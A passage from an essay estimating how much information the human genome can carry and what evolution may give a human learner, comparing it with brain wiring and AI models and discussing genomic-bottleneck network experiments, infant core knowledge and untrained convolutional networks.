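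In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained a network on data that contained no language. The data came from cellular automata, which are grids of cells in which each cell changes according to a rule about its neighbours. Each example followed a different random rule, so the network had to work out the rule from the first part of the sequence to predict the rest. The researchers kept only grids that a standard file-compression program could shrink by a moderate amount, which excluded both trivial patterns and pure noise.

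After about 160 million tokens of this, the network moved on to ordinary training on web text, mathematics or computer code. It learned 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than a network that started from random parameters, and its final predictions were up to 6 per cent better by a standard measure. Starting with the grids also worked better than starting with ten times as many tokens of web text. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the parts of the network that relate each token to earlier ones, which suggests that the network had learned from the grids how to find rules in the tokens it had just processed.

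The saving is modest, but it takes little extra computation because the early training is short and the later training goes faster. A short program can generate the grids, and they gave the network a useful prior without containing any facts about the world. The network still needed 160 million tokens of grids to acquire that prior.

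## How much information the human genome can carry

Training on patterned grids gave a network useful assumptions before it read any text, and evolution may have done something similar for newborns through their DNA. DNA is a long chain in which every position, called a base pair, holds one of four chemical letters. Picking one letter out of four takes two yes-or-no answers, so each position can hold at most 2 bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion positions:

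3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits = 775 megabytes.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, which allows one byte for each base pair. Text files store the letters that way, but the letters need only a quarter of that space. A person has two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but they match at about 999 of every 1,000 positions, so the second copy adds only a few megabytes.

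The upper limit of 775 megabytes is hard to dispute because it comes from counting base pairs. Lower estimates are less certain because they leave out DNA judged to be repetitive, useless or relevant only to organs other than the brain.

### Removing repetition

Kurzweil reached his estimate of 23 million bytes, about a thirtieth of the ceiling, by removing repetition. Roughly half of the human genome consists of sequences that have copied themselves many times. But the copies have picked up different mutations, and lossless compression, which preserves every letter, has to record those differences. DNA compression programs typically shrink the genome by only about a fifth, to around 620 megabytes.

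Kurzweil reaches 23 million bytes only by also discarding the differences. That may be reasonable, since most of them probably have no effect on the body, but this is a guess about biology that a compression program can't confirm.

### How much of the genome natural selection protects

A more direct way to find the useful DNA is to look for places where mutations do harm. Animals with a harmful mutation leave fewer descendants, so useful DNA changes more slowly over millions of years than useless DNA. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) looked for this effect in insertions and deletions, the mutations that add or remove letters. In useless DNA these fall more or less at random, so the lengths of the undisturbed stretches between them follow a predictable pattern. The researchers compared the genomes of pairs of mammals and found far more long undisturbed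 stretches than chance would leave.

Selection protects about 111 million positions that people share with horses, but only 69 million that they share with mice, whose DNA differs more from ours. Useful DNA outside protein-coding genes is gained and lost fairly quickly in evolution, so comparing people with a distant relative misses much of it. Rands and colleagues therefore extrapolated the trend to zero difference in DNA and estimated that selection now protects 253 million positions in people, or 8.2 per cent of the genome (range 7.1 to 9.2 per cent). At 2 bits each, those positions hold about 63 megabytes.

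This extrapolation assumes that the total amount of useful DNA stays constant over time, and could be somewhat too high. *Identifying a High Fraction of the Human Genome* separately compared people with 33 other mammals and found about 7 per cent. Only about an eighth of the protected DNA codes for proteins. Patel's remark that 1 to 2 per cent of the genome codes for proteins therefore leaves out most of the useful part, much of which controls when and where genes are active.

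ENCODE, a large project that catalogues biochemical activity in human DNA, gave a very different figure. It found some activity in about 80 per cent of the genome, which some scientists took to mean that 80 per cent has a function. The dispute is mainly about the meaning of "function". A cell may copy a stretch of DNA into RNA, or a protein may attach to it, even though deleting the stretch would not harm the animal. The 80 per cent figure also depends on which experiments the project ran and how strong a signal it required.

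The stricter definition is relevant to the genome argument because mutations in DNA that helped build a capable brain should usually have done some harm, and selection should have left a trace. ENCODE's results are also closer to Rands and colleagues' figure than the headline suggests. The parts of the catalogue most likely to matter, such as protein-coding sequences and the exact sites where proteins attach, cover about 9 per cent of the genome.

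### Protected letters and useful information

Two bits per protected position is probably too many. Different DNA sequences can specify the same protein, so selection often rules out some letters at a position while still allowing more than one. *Information Theory of Genomes* estimates that the most functional regions of human DNA hold closer to 1 bit per position on average. That would reduce the 63 megabytes to about 32.

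Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, raise a deeper objection to counting protected positions. They use a standard model in which a population starts with a random genome of 5 million letters and evolves until any single change would do harm. If each letter has an independent effect, selection replaces about three quarters of them. If the effect of every letter depends on all the others, the population reaches that point after about 17 improvements. Selection then protects all 5 million letters, although almost all of them are still the random ones the population started with.

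Real genomes fall between these extremes. Some protected letters are probably historical accidents that other parts of the genome now depend on. They take up space but don't encode anything about the world.

Counting can also miss information that is spread over many positions. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, simulated a trait that depends on 1,000 positions, each with a very small effect. Selection made the better version only slightly more common at each position, which stored about 0.09 bits per position. Together the positions held 88 bits and shifted the trait far from its random value, yet a search for strongly protected positions could miss all of them. Part of the 92 per cent of the genome without detectable selection may therefore hold some information, which is a good reason to treat 775 megabytes as the firm limit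 and lower figures as estimates.

The brain's share is even harder to work out. Many genes do the same job in several organs, such as extracting energy from sugar in both the liver and the brain, so the genome can't be divided cleanly between them. The table uses half as a round guess.

| What the estimate includes | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Every position, at 2 bits | 775 MB | A count |
| The whole genome after lossless compression | 620 MB | Typical results of compression programs |
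| Protected positions, at 2 bits | 63 MB | Comparisons between mammals |
| Protected positions, at 1 bit | 32 MB | A rough average |
| Half of that, for the brain | 16 MB | A guess |

Kurzweil's estimate of tens of megabytes is therefore plausible for the useful part of the genome, though removing repetition is a doubtful way to calculate that size.

A small genome can still contain a complex algorithm. *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning* (2015) starts from a genome of 715 megabytes, excludes parts that serve the immune system and the sense of smell, and concludes that the algorithm for general intelligence must be simple compared with modern software. But even 16 megabytes is equivalent to 400,000 lines of code at 40 characters a line, more than ten times as many as Carmack expects to be enough for AGI.

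### Comparing the genome with the brain's wiring

The adult brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, according to the counts in Khan and Venkatesan (2024), *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence*. Suppose the genome had to list every connection. Naming one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits, because 2³⁶ is roughly 69 billion. For each synapse, the list would have to name the neuron it connects to:

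10¹⁴ synapses × 36 bits = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits.

That list would take up 450 terabytes, about 600,000 times the size of the whole genome, without recording how strong each connection is. The list could be shorter, because most neurons connect mainly to others nearby. If every target were among the nearest 10,000 neurons, identifying each one would take about 13 bits, and the list would still be about 200,000 times the size of the genome.

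Not every animal has this mismatch. The tiny worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so a full list of its connections would take about 7 kilobytes. Its genome of roughly 100 million base pairs can hold 25 megabytes, enough to store the list thousands of times over. The human genome can only give rules for growing the wiring, and some of the final pattern has to come from chance or experience. But a short set of rules can generate a large and useful structure, so the size of a full list of human connections doesn't show how much of the brain's ability people have to learn.

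### Comparing the genome with an AI model

Patel assumes that a leading model has 5 trillion parameters. At 2 bytes each, they would take up 10 terabytes, about 13,000 times the size of the genome, so they couldn't fit in human DNA even if every letter were used to store them.

The comparison with training text is more direct, because step 2 of the argument is about missing data. On the estimate Knoche used, training text contains about 4 bits of new information per token, so 15 trillion tokens contain about 6 × 10¹³ bits. The genome could hold about a ten-thousandth of that, so evolution can't have given people a compressed copy of anything like a model's training text.

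However, the genome could add substantially to the information a person gets from a lifetime of hearing and reading language. Patel's 200 million tokens contain about 100 megabytes of information at the same rate, while the protected part of the genome may hold 32 to 63 megabytes. If some of this inherited information consists of good assumptions, like the one about the berry bush, it could explain much of the difference in data.

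### How fast evolution can add information

The genome's size limits how much information it can store. Useful information also takes time to evolve, which sets a second limit that doesn't depend on the number of base pairs.

Selection adds information by deciding which animals become parents. Suppose half of a population has a useful mutation and only that half reproduces. The whole next generation then has the mutation, and selection has settled one yes-or-no question, which is 1 bit. A species that can afford to lose only half its young in each generation can't settle many such questions at once. The geneticist Motoo Kimura turned this reasoning into a formula:

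bits gained per generation = L ÷ ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × L

Here L is the fitness that a population loses while better genes replace worse ones. In *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, Kimura (1960) used an estimate of 0.199 for L to calculate a gain of 0.29 bits per generation. He concluded that the ancestors of today's higher animals had gained about 10⁸ bits, or 12.5 megabytes, in 500 million years.

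Robert Worden derived a similar limit in 1995. If each pair of parents has N offspring on average, the information gain is at most log₂(N/2) bits per generation, which is 1 bit for four offspring and 3 bits for sixteen. All of an animal's traits share this gain, so Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, expects the brain to gain less than 1 bit per generation. Over two million years, or about 100,000 human generations, 1 bit per generation would add up to 12.5 kilobytes, about 2,000 words of plain text. If Worden is right, nearly all the inherited design of the human brain was already present in earlier mammals.

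Physicist David MacKay reached a far higher figure in 1999 by accounting for sexual reproduction. In his model, every position in the genome is either good or bad, and an animal's fitness is its number of good positions. With 10⁸ positions, some children will by chance have thousands more good ones than others. Removing the worse half raises the average by thousands of positions in one generation. Mating then shuffles the survivors' genes, which leaves plenty of variation for selection in the next generation. MacKay's limit is about the square root of the number of positions, or 10,000 bits per generation. Without the shuffling, his model gains only about 1 bit per generation.

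Worden objects that genes don't simply add up in this way. A chain of chemical reactions fails if any of its enzymes is missing, and an eye needs many parts that fit together. This is a good reason to doubt that real animals evolve at MacKay's rate. But Worden's limit is also open to doubt, because many small effects that multiply behave much like effects that add. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) explains that Kimura's link between the cost of selection and the information gained holds very generally for asexual populations but fails when sex recombines genes.

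Hledík and colleagues proved a more general limit:

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

- N is the number of individuals in the population. This is a different N from the number of offspring in Worden's formula.
- k is the number of parents that selection picks for each child, which is 2 for sexual reproduction.
- C measures, in bits, how far differences in fitness make the choice of a parent differ from a random draw.

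The limit is therefore the number of parents chosen times the information in each choice. With a population of 10,000 and a C of 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation.

The older limits were lower because they assumed that selection reliably spreads a useful mutation through the whole population, which takes a lot of selection. In a population of limited size, the fate of most mutations depends on chance, and a small total amount of selection can slightly shift the odds at a great many positions. The table shows how much information each limit would allow over 100,000 generations.

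| Source of the limit | Bits per generation | Total over 100,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Kimura | 0.29 | 3.6 kilobytes |
| Worden, with four offspring per pair | 1 | 12.5 kilobytes |
| Hledík and colleagues | 600 | 7.5 megabytes |
| MacKay | 10,000 at first | All 12.5 megabytes in his model genome, well before the end |

At 600 bits per generation, selection could shape a tenth of the human genome in about a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this probably didn't happen, because some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions would have undone earlier gains. But given their result, the speed of evolution doesn't set a firm limit below the 775-megabyte ceiling, because animals have had far more than the roughly 10 million generations needed to fill the whole genome at that rate.

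These calculations are easy to get wrong. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky derived a tighter limit by assuming that selection removes about one harmful mutation per death and that one letter in 100 million mutates per generation. Under these assumptions, selection could maintain only about 100 million useful letters, or 25 megabytes. He withdrew the calculation after his own simulation of a sexually reproducing population gave a different result. He still considered about 1 bit per generation realistic, since species don't seem to gain thousands of bits per generation. The slow rates may well be closer to what happened, even though they are not strict limits.

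### Inheritance outside the DNA sequence

A genome can't grow into a person on its own. It needs the working machinery of an egg, including the molecules that translate DNA into proteins. The translation table assigns each of 64 three-letter DNA words to one of 20 protein building blocks or a stop signal, which takes fewer than 300 bits. The mother's genes specify most of the egg's other contents, so counting the egg separately would mostly count the same information twice. The egg's mitochondria, which provide cells with energy, have their own genome, but it has only about 16,600 base pairs and adds 4 kilobytes.

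Epigenetic marks are chemical tags that affect which genes are active. The best-known kind can appear at about 28 million places in the human genome. If every place stored one bit in each of the genome's two copies, the tags would add 7 megabytes, which is less than 1 per cent of the genome's own capacity. The real contribution is probably much smaller, because the embryo erases most of its parents' tags soon after fertilisation.

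The womb affects the developing brain through nutrients, hormones and sounds. Poor conditions there can do lasting damage, but that doesn't mean the womb passes on much evolved knowledge. It could do so only if useful differences between wombs passed from mother to daughter over many generations independently of DNA. The sounds a baby hears before birth count as data.

Inheritance outside DNA therefore probably could not raise the limit much. Even if it made the total ten times larger, a list of the brain's connections would still be nearly 60,000 times larger than that new total, and a model with 5 trillion parameters would be about 1,300 times larger.

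The machinery does matter to anyone who wants to copy the design into a computer. A protein folds into shape because of physics, so the DNA doesn't have to describe the folding. A program that simulated the growth of a brain would have to include that physics, so it could be longer than the genome.

Culture also passes from one generation to the next, but children learn it through speech, books and demonstrations. It is therefore part of the data a person learns from, and including it in the inherited starting point as well would count it twice. For example, people have taught the multiplication tables for centuries, but each child still has to learn them, and the words a teacher uses to teach them are already among Patel's 200 million tokens.

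## How a small genome can produce innate abilities

The human genome is too small to list the brain's connections, and other mammals have genomes of about the same size. Yet many animals can do complicated things within hours of birth. This is possible because the genome's size limits only the length of the inherited description, and a short description can produce something very large and sometimes very skilful.

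### Short descriptions of large networks

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. This program, for example, lays out a trillion neurons in a square grid and connects each one to its four nearest neighbours:

```
for x in range(1000000):
    for y in range(1000000):
        connect (x, y) to (x+1, y), (x-1, y), (x, y+1), (x, y-1)
```

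The program is about 120 characters long, or roughly 1,000 bits. Listing the same connections individually would take 20 terabytes, because each neuron has four neighbours and identifying each neighbour takes about 40 bits. Adding a zero to each of the program's two large numbers would make the network a hundred times larger and the program only two characters longer.

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador uses the same grid as an example and admits that such a nervous system wouldn't be very interesting. He also gives a rule with a more useful result, which is to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. A program that followed this rule would fit on a few pages, like the perfect chess program described earlier, but it could need an enormous amount of computation, which Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure.

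However, most large networks have no short description. Descriptions of n bits can specify at most 2ⁿ different networks, whatever the networks' size. There are vastly more ways to connect 86 billion neurons than there are possible human genomes, so a genome can specify only the rare arrangements that follow from a compact set of rules.

Unrelated facts don't follow from compact rules. Knowing the capital of Australia doesn't help anyone work out the boiling point of alcohol, so each fact needs its own space. At 100 bits per fact, the 16 megabytes guessed above for the brain's share of the genome would hold about 1.3 million facts, leaving no room for instructions to build the brain. The full 775 megabytes would hold 62 million if the genome did nothing else. Evolution also needs many generations to store anything, which rules out nearly everything in an encyclopedia. People must therefore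 learn the many separate facts they know, although they may inherit a good way of learning them.

### Zador's case for innate behaviour

Many animals have almost no time to learn, so Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, which stores rules for wiring the brain. A squirrel can jump between trees within months of birth, a colt can walk within hours, and a spider is ready to hunt as soon as it hatches. Many AI researchers think that children learn quickly because they have a powerful, undiscovered algorithm for learning from unlabelled experience, but Zador doubts that this is the whole explanation.

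His best evidence comes from deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows that differ in length and complexity. When foster mothers of one species raise pups of another, the pups still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. They can't have learned the design from their foster mothers, so the difference must be largely inherited.

Zador also gives an evolutionary reason to expect innate skill. Suppose one species has 98 per cent of its adult ability at birth, while another starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up. If the adults are equally capable, the first species will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive that month. Natural selection favours learning when it makes the adults more capable, for instance because conditions change too fast for evolution to keep up. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn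 where the local ones are.

Innate abilities and learning often work together. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, become active only when the rat is in a particular place. Pups form a map out of such cells the first time they explore outside the nest. The ability to make maps therefore seems to be innate, but each map depends on what the rat has explored.

Zador therefore thinks AI researchers are wrong to compare training a network from random parameters with the learning a person does in one lifetime, because the training also has to accomplish what evolution did. He suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for it as supervised learning. On this view, much of the human advantage in data efficiency comes from evolution.

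Byrnes and Zador both start from the small genome but reach nearly opposite conclusions. Byrnes infers that the cortex runs a simple, general learning algorithm. Zador denies that animal brains are blank slates with a general-purpose learner, and argues that only a machine structured like a brain could match people. Genome size can't settle this disagreement, since a few megabytes could hold either a general learning rule or a large collection of specialised wiring rules. Zador also notes that the parts of the cortex that handle sight and sound have similar wiring, which Byrnes uses as evidence.

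The animal examples are also far from general competence. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to shape how spiders hunt, but it never selected people for writing software, and Zador himself calls people an outlier because they spend so long learning. His claim about machines looks weaker than it did in 2019, when he wrote that artificial networks couldn't approach a four-year-old's language or reasoning. Models whose design takes little from the brain's wiring have since become good at both.

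### Newborn animals and what they see

A colt that walks within hours of birth has had very little practice. It moved its legs in the womb but never had to support its own weight. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives other examples of behaviour that seems to come from development alone, such as newly hatched turtles heading for the sea. But observations like these can't show exactly what an animal learned in its first hours, because that requires controlling everything it sees.

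Researchers can't ethically do this with human babies, and each baby completes only a few test trials. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* describes using newly hatched chicks instead. A chick can move around on its first day and doesn't need a parent, so researchers can raise it alone in a chamber where the only objects are on screens. Chicks become attached to the first conspicuous moving object they see and try to stay near it. A computer can therefore show the familiar object from a new angle on one screen and a different object on another, and record which one the chick approaches.

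*The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports three experiments of this kind, which recorded chicks around the clock for up to two weeks. Each chick grew up with a single virtual object, shown either with solid surfaces or as a line drawing. The object turned through a 60-degree range of views in one experiment and all the way round in another, and the third used flat shapes. In all three, the chicks recognised objects with surfaces but not line drawings of them. So a chick can learn from a single object, but whatever ability it inherits doesn't work on every kind of picture.

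Chicks can learn to recognise things after seeing only one object. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) tested whether machines need more data than chicks by giving both the same data. The researchers built virtual copies of the chicks' chambers, recorded what a simulated chick would see while moving around, and used those images to train vision transformers, which apply the network design behind language models to pictures. In tests with the same images used to test the chicks, the transformers also recognised the object from new viewpoints.

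This result suggests that recognising an object from a new angle needs little innate knowledge of objects, because a general-purpose network can learn to do it from a chick's experience. Unlike the chicks, though, the transformers had help from labels, because the researchers read out their answers with a simple classifier trained on some of the labelled test images and checked on others. Recognising one object is also only a small part of what a chick can do, and the experiment doesn't explain why a chick follows the object.

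### Building a large network from a small one

Zador and three colleagues later tested whether a compact code can hold a working skill. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, began with a network that recognises handwritten digits. It has 784 inputs, one for each pixel, 800 neurons in the middle and 10 outputs, with 636,010 parameters in all. Their method works like this:

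1. Every neuron gets a label of ten binary digits. For a pixel, five digits give its horizontal position and five its vertical position. The middle neurons are simply numbered from 1 to 800.
2. The large network starts with random connections and trains briefly, on 10,000 images.
3. A much smaller "genomic" network learns to predict the strength of each connection from the labels of the two neurons it joins. It takes in 20 digits and gives out one number.
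4. The small network's predictions replace all the connection strengths in the large network.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, starting from the new connections, 500 times.

In practice, each layer of the large network has its own small network. In one version, the small networks had 1,973 parameters altogether, too few to store hundreds of thousands of connection strengths individually, so they had to encode patterns in them. The labels help because neighbouring pixels have similar labels. A simple numbering rule produces the labels, so the genome doesn't need to store them either. They represent the surface molecules on real neurons that help guide growing nerve fibres to their targets.

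The researchers then built the large network from the small ones and tested it on new images without further training. They did the same for colour photographs in ten categories, such as cats and aeroplanes. Random guessing would score 10 per cent on either task.

| Task | Compression | Score before any training | Score of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
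| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Shuffling the generated strengths among the connections in the digit network cut its score to 10 per cent, so the skill depended on the pattern of connections. The method also worked on the video game BeamRider, where a network with 3.3 million parameters, compressed roughly 3,500-fold, played almost as well from the start as a trained one.

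The brain would need far more compression than this. A list of its connections would be about 600,000 times the size of the whole genome, and that ratio is around 170 times the one for BeamRider. Larger networks may compress better, because the length of each neuron's label grows slowly with the number of neurons, and even 86 billion neurons need labels of only 37 binary digits. But label length sets only the minimum size of the genomic network, and nobody knows how much larger the network would have to be to produce a capable brain.

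A good start also didn't make the networks learn faster. On the photographs, the compressed networks began well ahead of networks with random connections, then improved along the same curve. An innate skill of this kind saves the examples needed to reach the starting level but none after that. Inherited structure could explain why people learn unfamiliar jobs from so little data only if it also helped with new tasks.

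Shuvaev and colleagues tested this by moving networks from one task to another, with mixed results:

- Starting from a network built for digits didn't help with pictures of clothing, and learning was slightly slower than from random connections.
- Starting from a network built for photographs cut training on house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one. Copying every parameter of the trained network worked equally well, but took 92 times as many numbers.
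- When only the first layer came from the photograph task, the compressed version reached 50 per cent on house numbers in 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy.
- Inheriting only the last two layers made learning slower than starting at random.

The early layers of such networks detect simple features found in many kinds of picture, while the last layers deal with particular categories. Compression kept the widely useful features and sometimes dropped details that got in the way. Similarly, a simulated running animal often learned to tumble or slide along on its back under ordinary training, but it ran normally when a compressed network controlled it. When the researchers increased gravity by 50%, neither kind of network did well at first, but the compressed networks adapted much faster.

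Producing innate skill in these experiments took a lot of training. For digits, the 500 rounds involved 5 million image presentations, or about 83 passes through the training images, compared with about 20 for ordinary training. The method also writes what each large network has learned back into its genome, which real evolution can't do. The experiments show that a compact genome can hold a useful skill, but not that natural selection would produce such a genome.

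Copying part of a trained network is a simpler form of inheritance. In *Genes in Intelligent Agents*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2023) evolved simulated creatures that crossed obstacles, and passed on two of the six layers in each creature's control network. Before any training, newborns in the hundredth generation moved slowly towards the finishing line, while creatures with random networks flailed about. The evolved creatures also did better on some new obstacles than creatures that had inherited a complete pretrained network. But the copied layers are raw parameters, and the genome is far too small to store a third of the brain's synapses this way.

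### Inheriting a structure to learn with

A genome can also build a structure that makes later learning easier, without supplying a finished skill. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) tries this with reservoir computing, in which a fixed network with internal loops (the reservoir) turns its input into complex patterns of activity, and only the connections that read out the answer need training.

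Their networks received a string of ones and zeros, one digit at a time. One task was to say whether the last few digits contained an odd or even number of ones. The other was to say whether the newest digit matched an earlier digit. After a single module learned the shortest version of a task, the researchers added copies of it one at a time, each to handle a version that required remembering one more digit.

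The copies have the same internal wiring, but the links from each module to the next have to differ. Each module has 80 neurons, so each link has 80 × 80 = 6,400 connection strengths, and the 38 links in a network that handles up to 40 digits have 243,200. Hamidi and colleagues replaced these with a genomic network that has three layers of 16 neurons. It predicts each strength from the position of the module and the two neurons being connected, and its size stays nearly constant as the researchers add modules.

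Networks built this way solved equally hard tasks with far fewer trainable parameters. With smaller modules, they also withstood random changes to their links better. Their links were much more regular. Combinations of two to six basic patterns could reproduce the links between the first 30 modules fairly accurately, while links trained directly needed more than 20. However, some of the genomic networks took a long time to start learning, depending on their random starting values.

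The tasks suit this method unusually well, because remembering each additional digit requires much the same operation. It is less clear whether one small network could link modules that do very different jobs. The genomic network also generated only the links between modules, while the first module and the readout connections were trained in the ordinary way.

Brains have a similar kind of repetition, which Granier, Wilmes and colleagues (2026), in *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation*, use to describe the cortex compactly. They imagine a cortex with 10 areas, each containing 10 types of cell and 100 neurons of each type. Recording whether each neuron connects to each other neuron takes 100 million bits. Recording only how each type in one area connects to each type in another, with four kinds of connection to choose from, takes 20,000. If every pair of areas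 also follows one of four standard plans, the total falls to 1,000 bits. (The paper prints higher totals, but these follow from its formulas.)

Granier and colleagues then searched for such a plan by simulated evolution. In each generation, they wired 32 small networks in different ways, trained each on a simple sorting task, and slightly changed the best plan to produce the next generation. The search found wiring that carries out a version of backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, which calculates how each connection should change to reduce an error. A larger network with the same wiring reached 96 per cent on the task.

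This result is some of the most direct support for step 3 of the argument, because a short genetic code specified the wiring for a general way of learning. But the researchers made the search much easier by supplying types of neuron and connection that they already knew could carry out backpropagation. Today's models already use backpropagation and still need large amounts of data, so it isn't the data-saving procedure that step 3 requires.

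### Kurzweil, Myers and the meaning of complexity

At a conference in 2010, Kurzweil said that the design of the brain is in the genome. He estimated that the part describing the brain is about 25 million bytes after compression, equivalent to a million lines of code. The biologist PZ Myers replied on his blog that Kurzweil had misunderstood development. He argued that the genome is more like data, and that the program is the growth of the organism, in which proteins fold and interact while cells respond to one another and their surroundings. In his view, even a complete DNA sequence therefore wouldn't show how a brain works. Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to work out the brain from its DNA and had used the genome only to estimate how much information the design contains.

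Myers was right that the DNA sequence isn't enough, since a computer would also have to simulate the chemistry of living cells to grow a brain from it. But the same chemistry builds livers and oak trees, so little of that extra code would be specific to thinking. Kurzweil's estimate can therefore be a fair measure of the brain's inherited design, but it tells us almost nothing about how hard the design is to understand, because a million lines of code in an unknown language could take a very long time to decipher.

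*Lost in translation* makes the stronger claim that much of the brain's functional architecture can't be the same in everyone, because the genome holds only 6 billion bits and the brain before birth holds an estimated 100 trillion. But the larger figure comes from counting synapses, which doesn't measure the length of the shortest description that would produce them. The grid program, for example, produces the same trillion-neuron network every time from about 1,000 bits. The genome's size prevents a detail from being the same in everyone only if no short rule can generate it and people don't all have the same relevant experience.

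The geneticist Kevin Mitchell and the computer scientist Nick Cheney compare the genome to a generative model in *The genomic code* (2025). An AI image generator can turn a short list of numbers into a detailed picture. In their analogy, evolution adjusts a compressed set of variables in the genome, and development decodes them into an organism. No single gene describes a particular part of the brain, because each trait depends on many genes and each gene affects many traits. Mitchell and Cheney think this indirect encoding helps explain why development can tolerate many small disturbances and why mutations can produce slightly different animals that still work.

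The 775-megabyte limit on what a newborn inherits remains roughly right when the decoding machinery is included, because genes specify most of that machinery too. The analogy could obscure this, since nearly all the information in an image generator is in the decoder's parameters rather than in the short list of numbers. If development relied on a similarly large store of information outside the genome, the genome's size would greatly understate what a newborn inherits. An engineer could also leave out cells and proteins and write the wiring rules in a form that a computer can use directly, as Shuvaev and colleagues did.

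## What evolution gave the human learner

A few megabytes of genetic information could hold very different things, and an engineer who wants to copy human learning needs to know which of them evolution chose. Researchers have four main suggestions:

- knowledge of objects, numbers, places and people
- an architecture, meaning a helpful pattern of wiring
- a better rule for learning from experience
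- rewards and goals that direct learning towards useful things

All four could be partly right, but they have different implications for step 3 of the argument. Someone might discover a better learning rule in one go, whereas a long list of inherited rewards could fit easily in the genome and still take years to work out item by item.

### What babies seem to know

Elizabeth Spelke and other psychologists argue that people begin life with core knowledge, a few separate systems for thinking about objects, other people, number and space. Most of the evidence comes from how long babies look at things. Researchers show a baby the same scene until the baby loses interest, then change it. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* explains that longer looking at the new scene suggests the baby noticed the difference. A baby who stares when one solid object seems to pass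 through another presumably didn't expect it to.

According to *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, infants expect objects to be solid and to go on existing, and expect people to pursue goals efficiently. Spelke also lists the expectations that objects move along continuous paths and fall when nothing holds them up. *A cross-cultural investigation of people's intuitive beliefs about the origins of cognition* cites evidence that babies a few hours old, who have had little time to learn, prefer to look at a group of objects that matches the number of sounds they hear. Fish and insects can recognise numbers too, which suggests that the ability is old.

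Results from older babies are harder to interpret. At about five months, infants show that they can keep a hidden object in mind, and *Primary Cognitive Categories Are Determined by Their Invariances* concludes that they acquire this ability rather than being born with it. By then a baby has been awake for well over a thousand hours. But an inherited ability can also appear late, just as baby teeth come in at around six months without practice.

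The linguist Daniel Everett goes further and wants evidence from better methods than measuring babies' sucking or eye movements. A commentary on *An Evaluation of Universal Grammar and the Phonological Mind* replies that this arbitrarily dismisses a very large body of research. Everett's requirement seems too strict, since researchers can measure little else in a newborn, though looking time is only indirect evidence of what a baby knows.

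Core knowledge could help explain why people beat a network that starts from random parameters, especially in games full of objects and enemies. But it is a poor explanation of why people can learn so much more than other animals, including skills such as accounting, because *Are prime numbers special?* describes core knowledge systems in many species.

### Wiring that works before training

The case for architecture rests partly on networks that resemble the brain before they have learned anything. Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner tested such networks in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (2025). They built networks of three common designs, left the connections random and showed them pictures. They then fitted a simple formula to predict activity in the visual areas of monkeys and people who had seen the same pictures from each network's responses.

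One of the designs was the convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image. ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* reports that adding more random features to the last layer helped all three designs, but convolutional networks far more than the others. Some of these then predicted activity in the monkeys' higher visual areas about as well as AlexNet, a network trained on labelled photographs. For people, the best untrained networks came close to AlexNet in the early visual areas and reached about 70 per cent of its performance in the higher ones. Scrambling the pixels, so that each detector sampled scattered points instead of a patch, made the predictions much worse.

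Bonner thinks the right blueprint could dramatically speed up learning. But the best untrained network was far worse than AlexNet at telling scenes apart, and its resemblance to the brain doesn't show how much data it would need to match AlexNet. *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment* (Wang and Ponce, 2025) makes the more modest claim that structure can help explain why untrained networks match the brain.

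Matching brain activity is also a weak test of how well something learns. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) found that an untrained network matched the first visual area of the human cortex better than one trained by backpropagation, though the untrained network classified 10 per cent of test images correctly and the trained one 75 per cent. The untrained network's correlation with the brain data was only 0.053, where 1 would be a perfect match. Training can also hide differences in design. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues found in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* that, after training and fitting, nine different architectures all predicted activity in a higher visual area well.

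Flies provide more direct evidence that a genome can build this kind of architecture. *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system* describes the fly's visual centre as a nearly literal convolutional network. Its columns form a regular hexagonal grid, and each cell type does the same job at every point in the image. Flies raised in darkness show only subtle changes in visual behaviour, so the wiring seems to need little visual experience, although spontaneous activity before the adult fly emerges may help shape it.

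Human vision is less regular than a convolutional network. xcorr's *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?* (2021) calls the repeated detectors in these networks a crude approximation of the visual system's layout. A design suited to images also gives no obvious help with contract law or programming, so if architecture explains human competence, it must include something more general.

### A better learning rule

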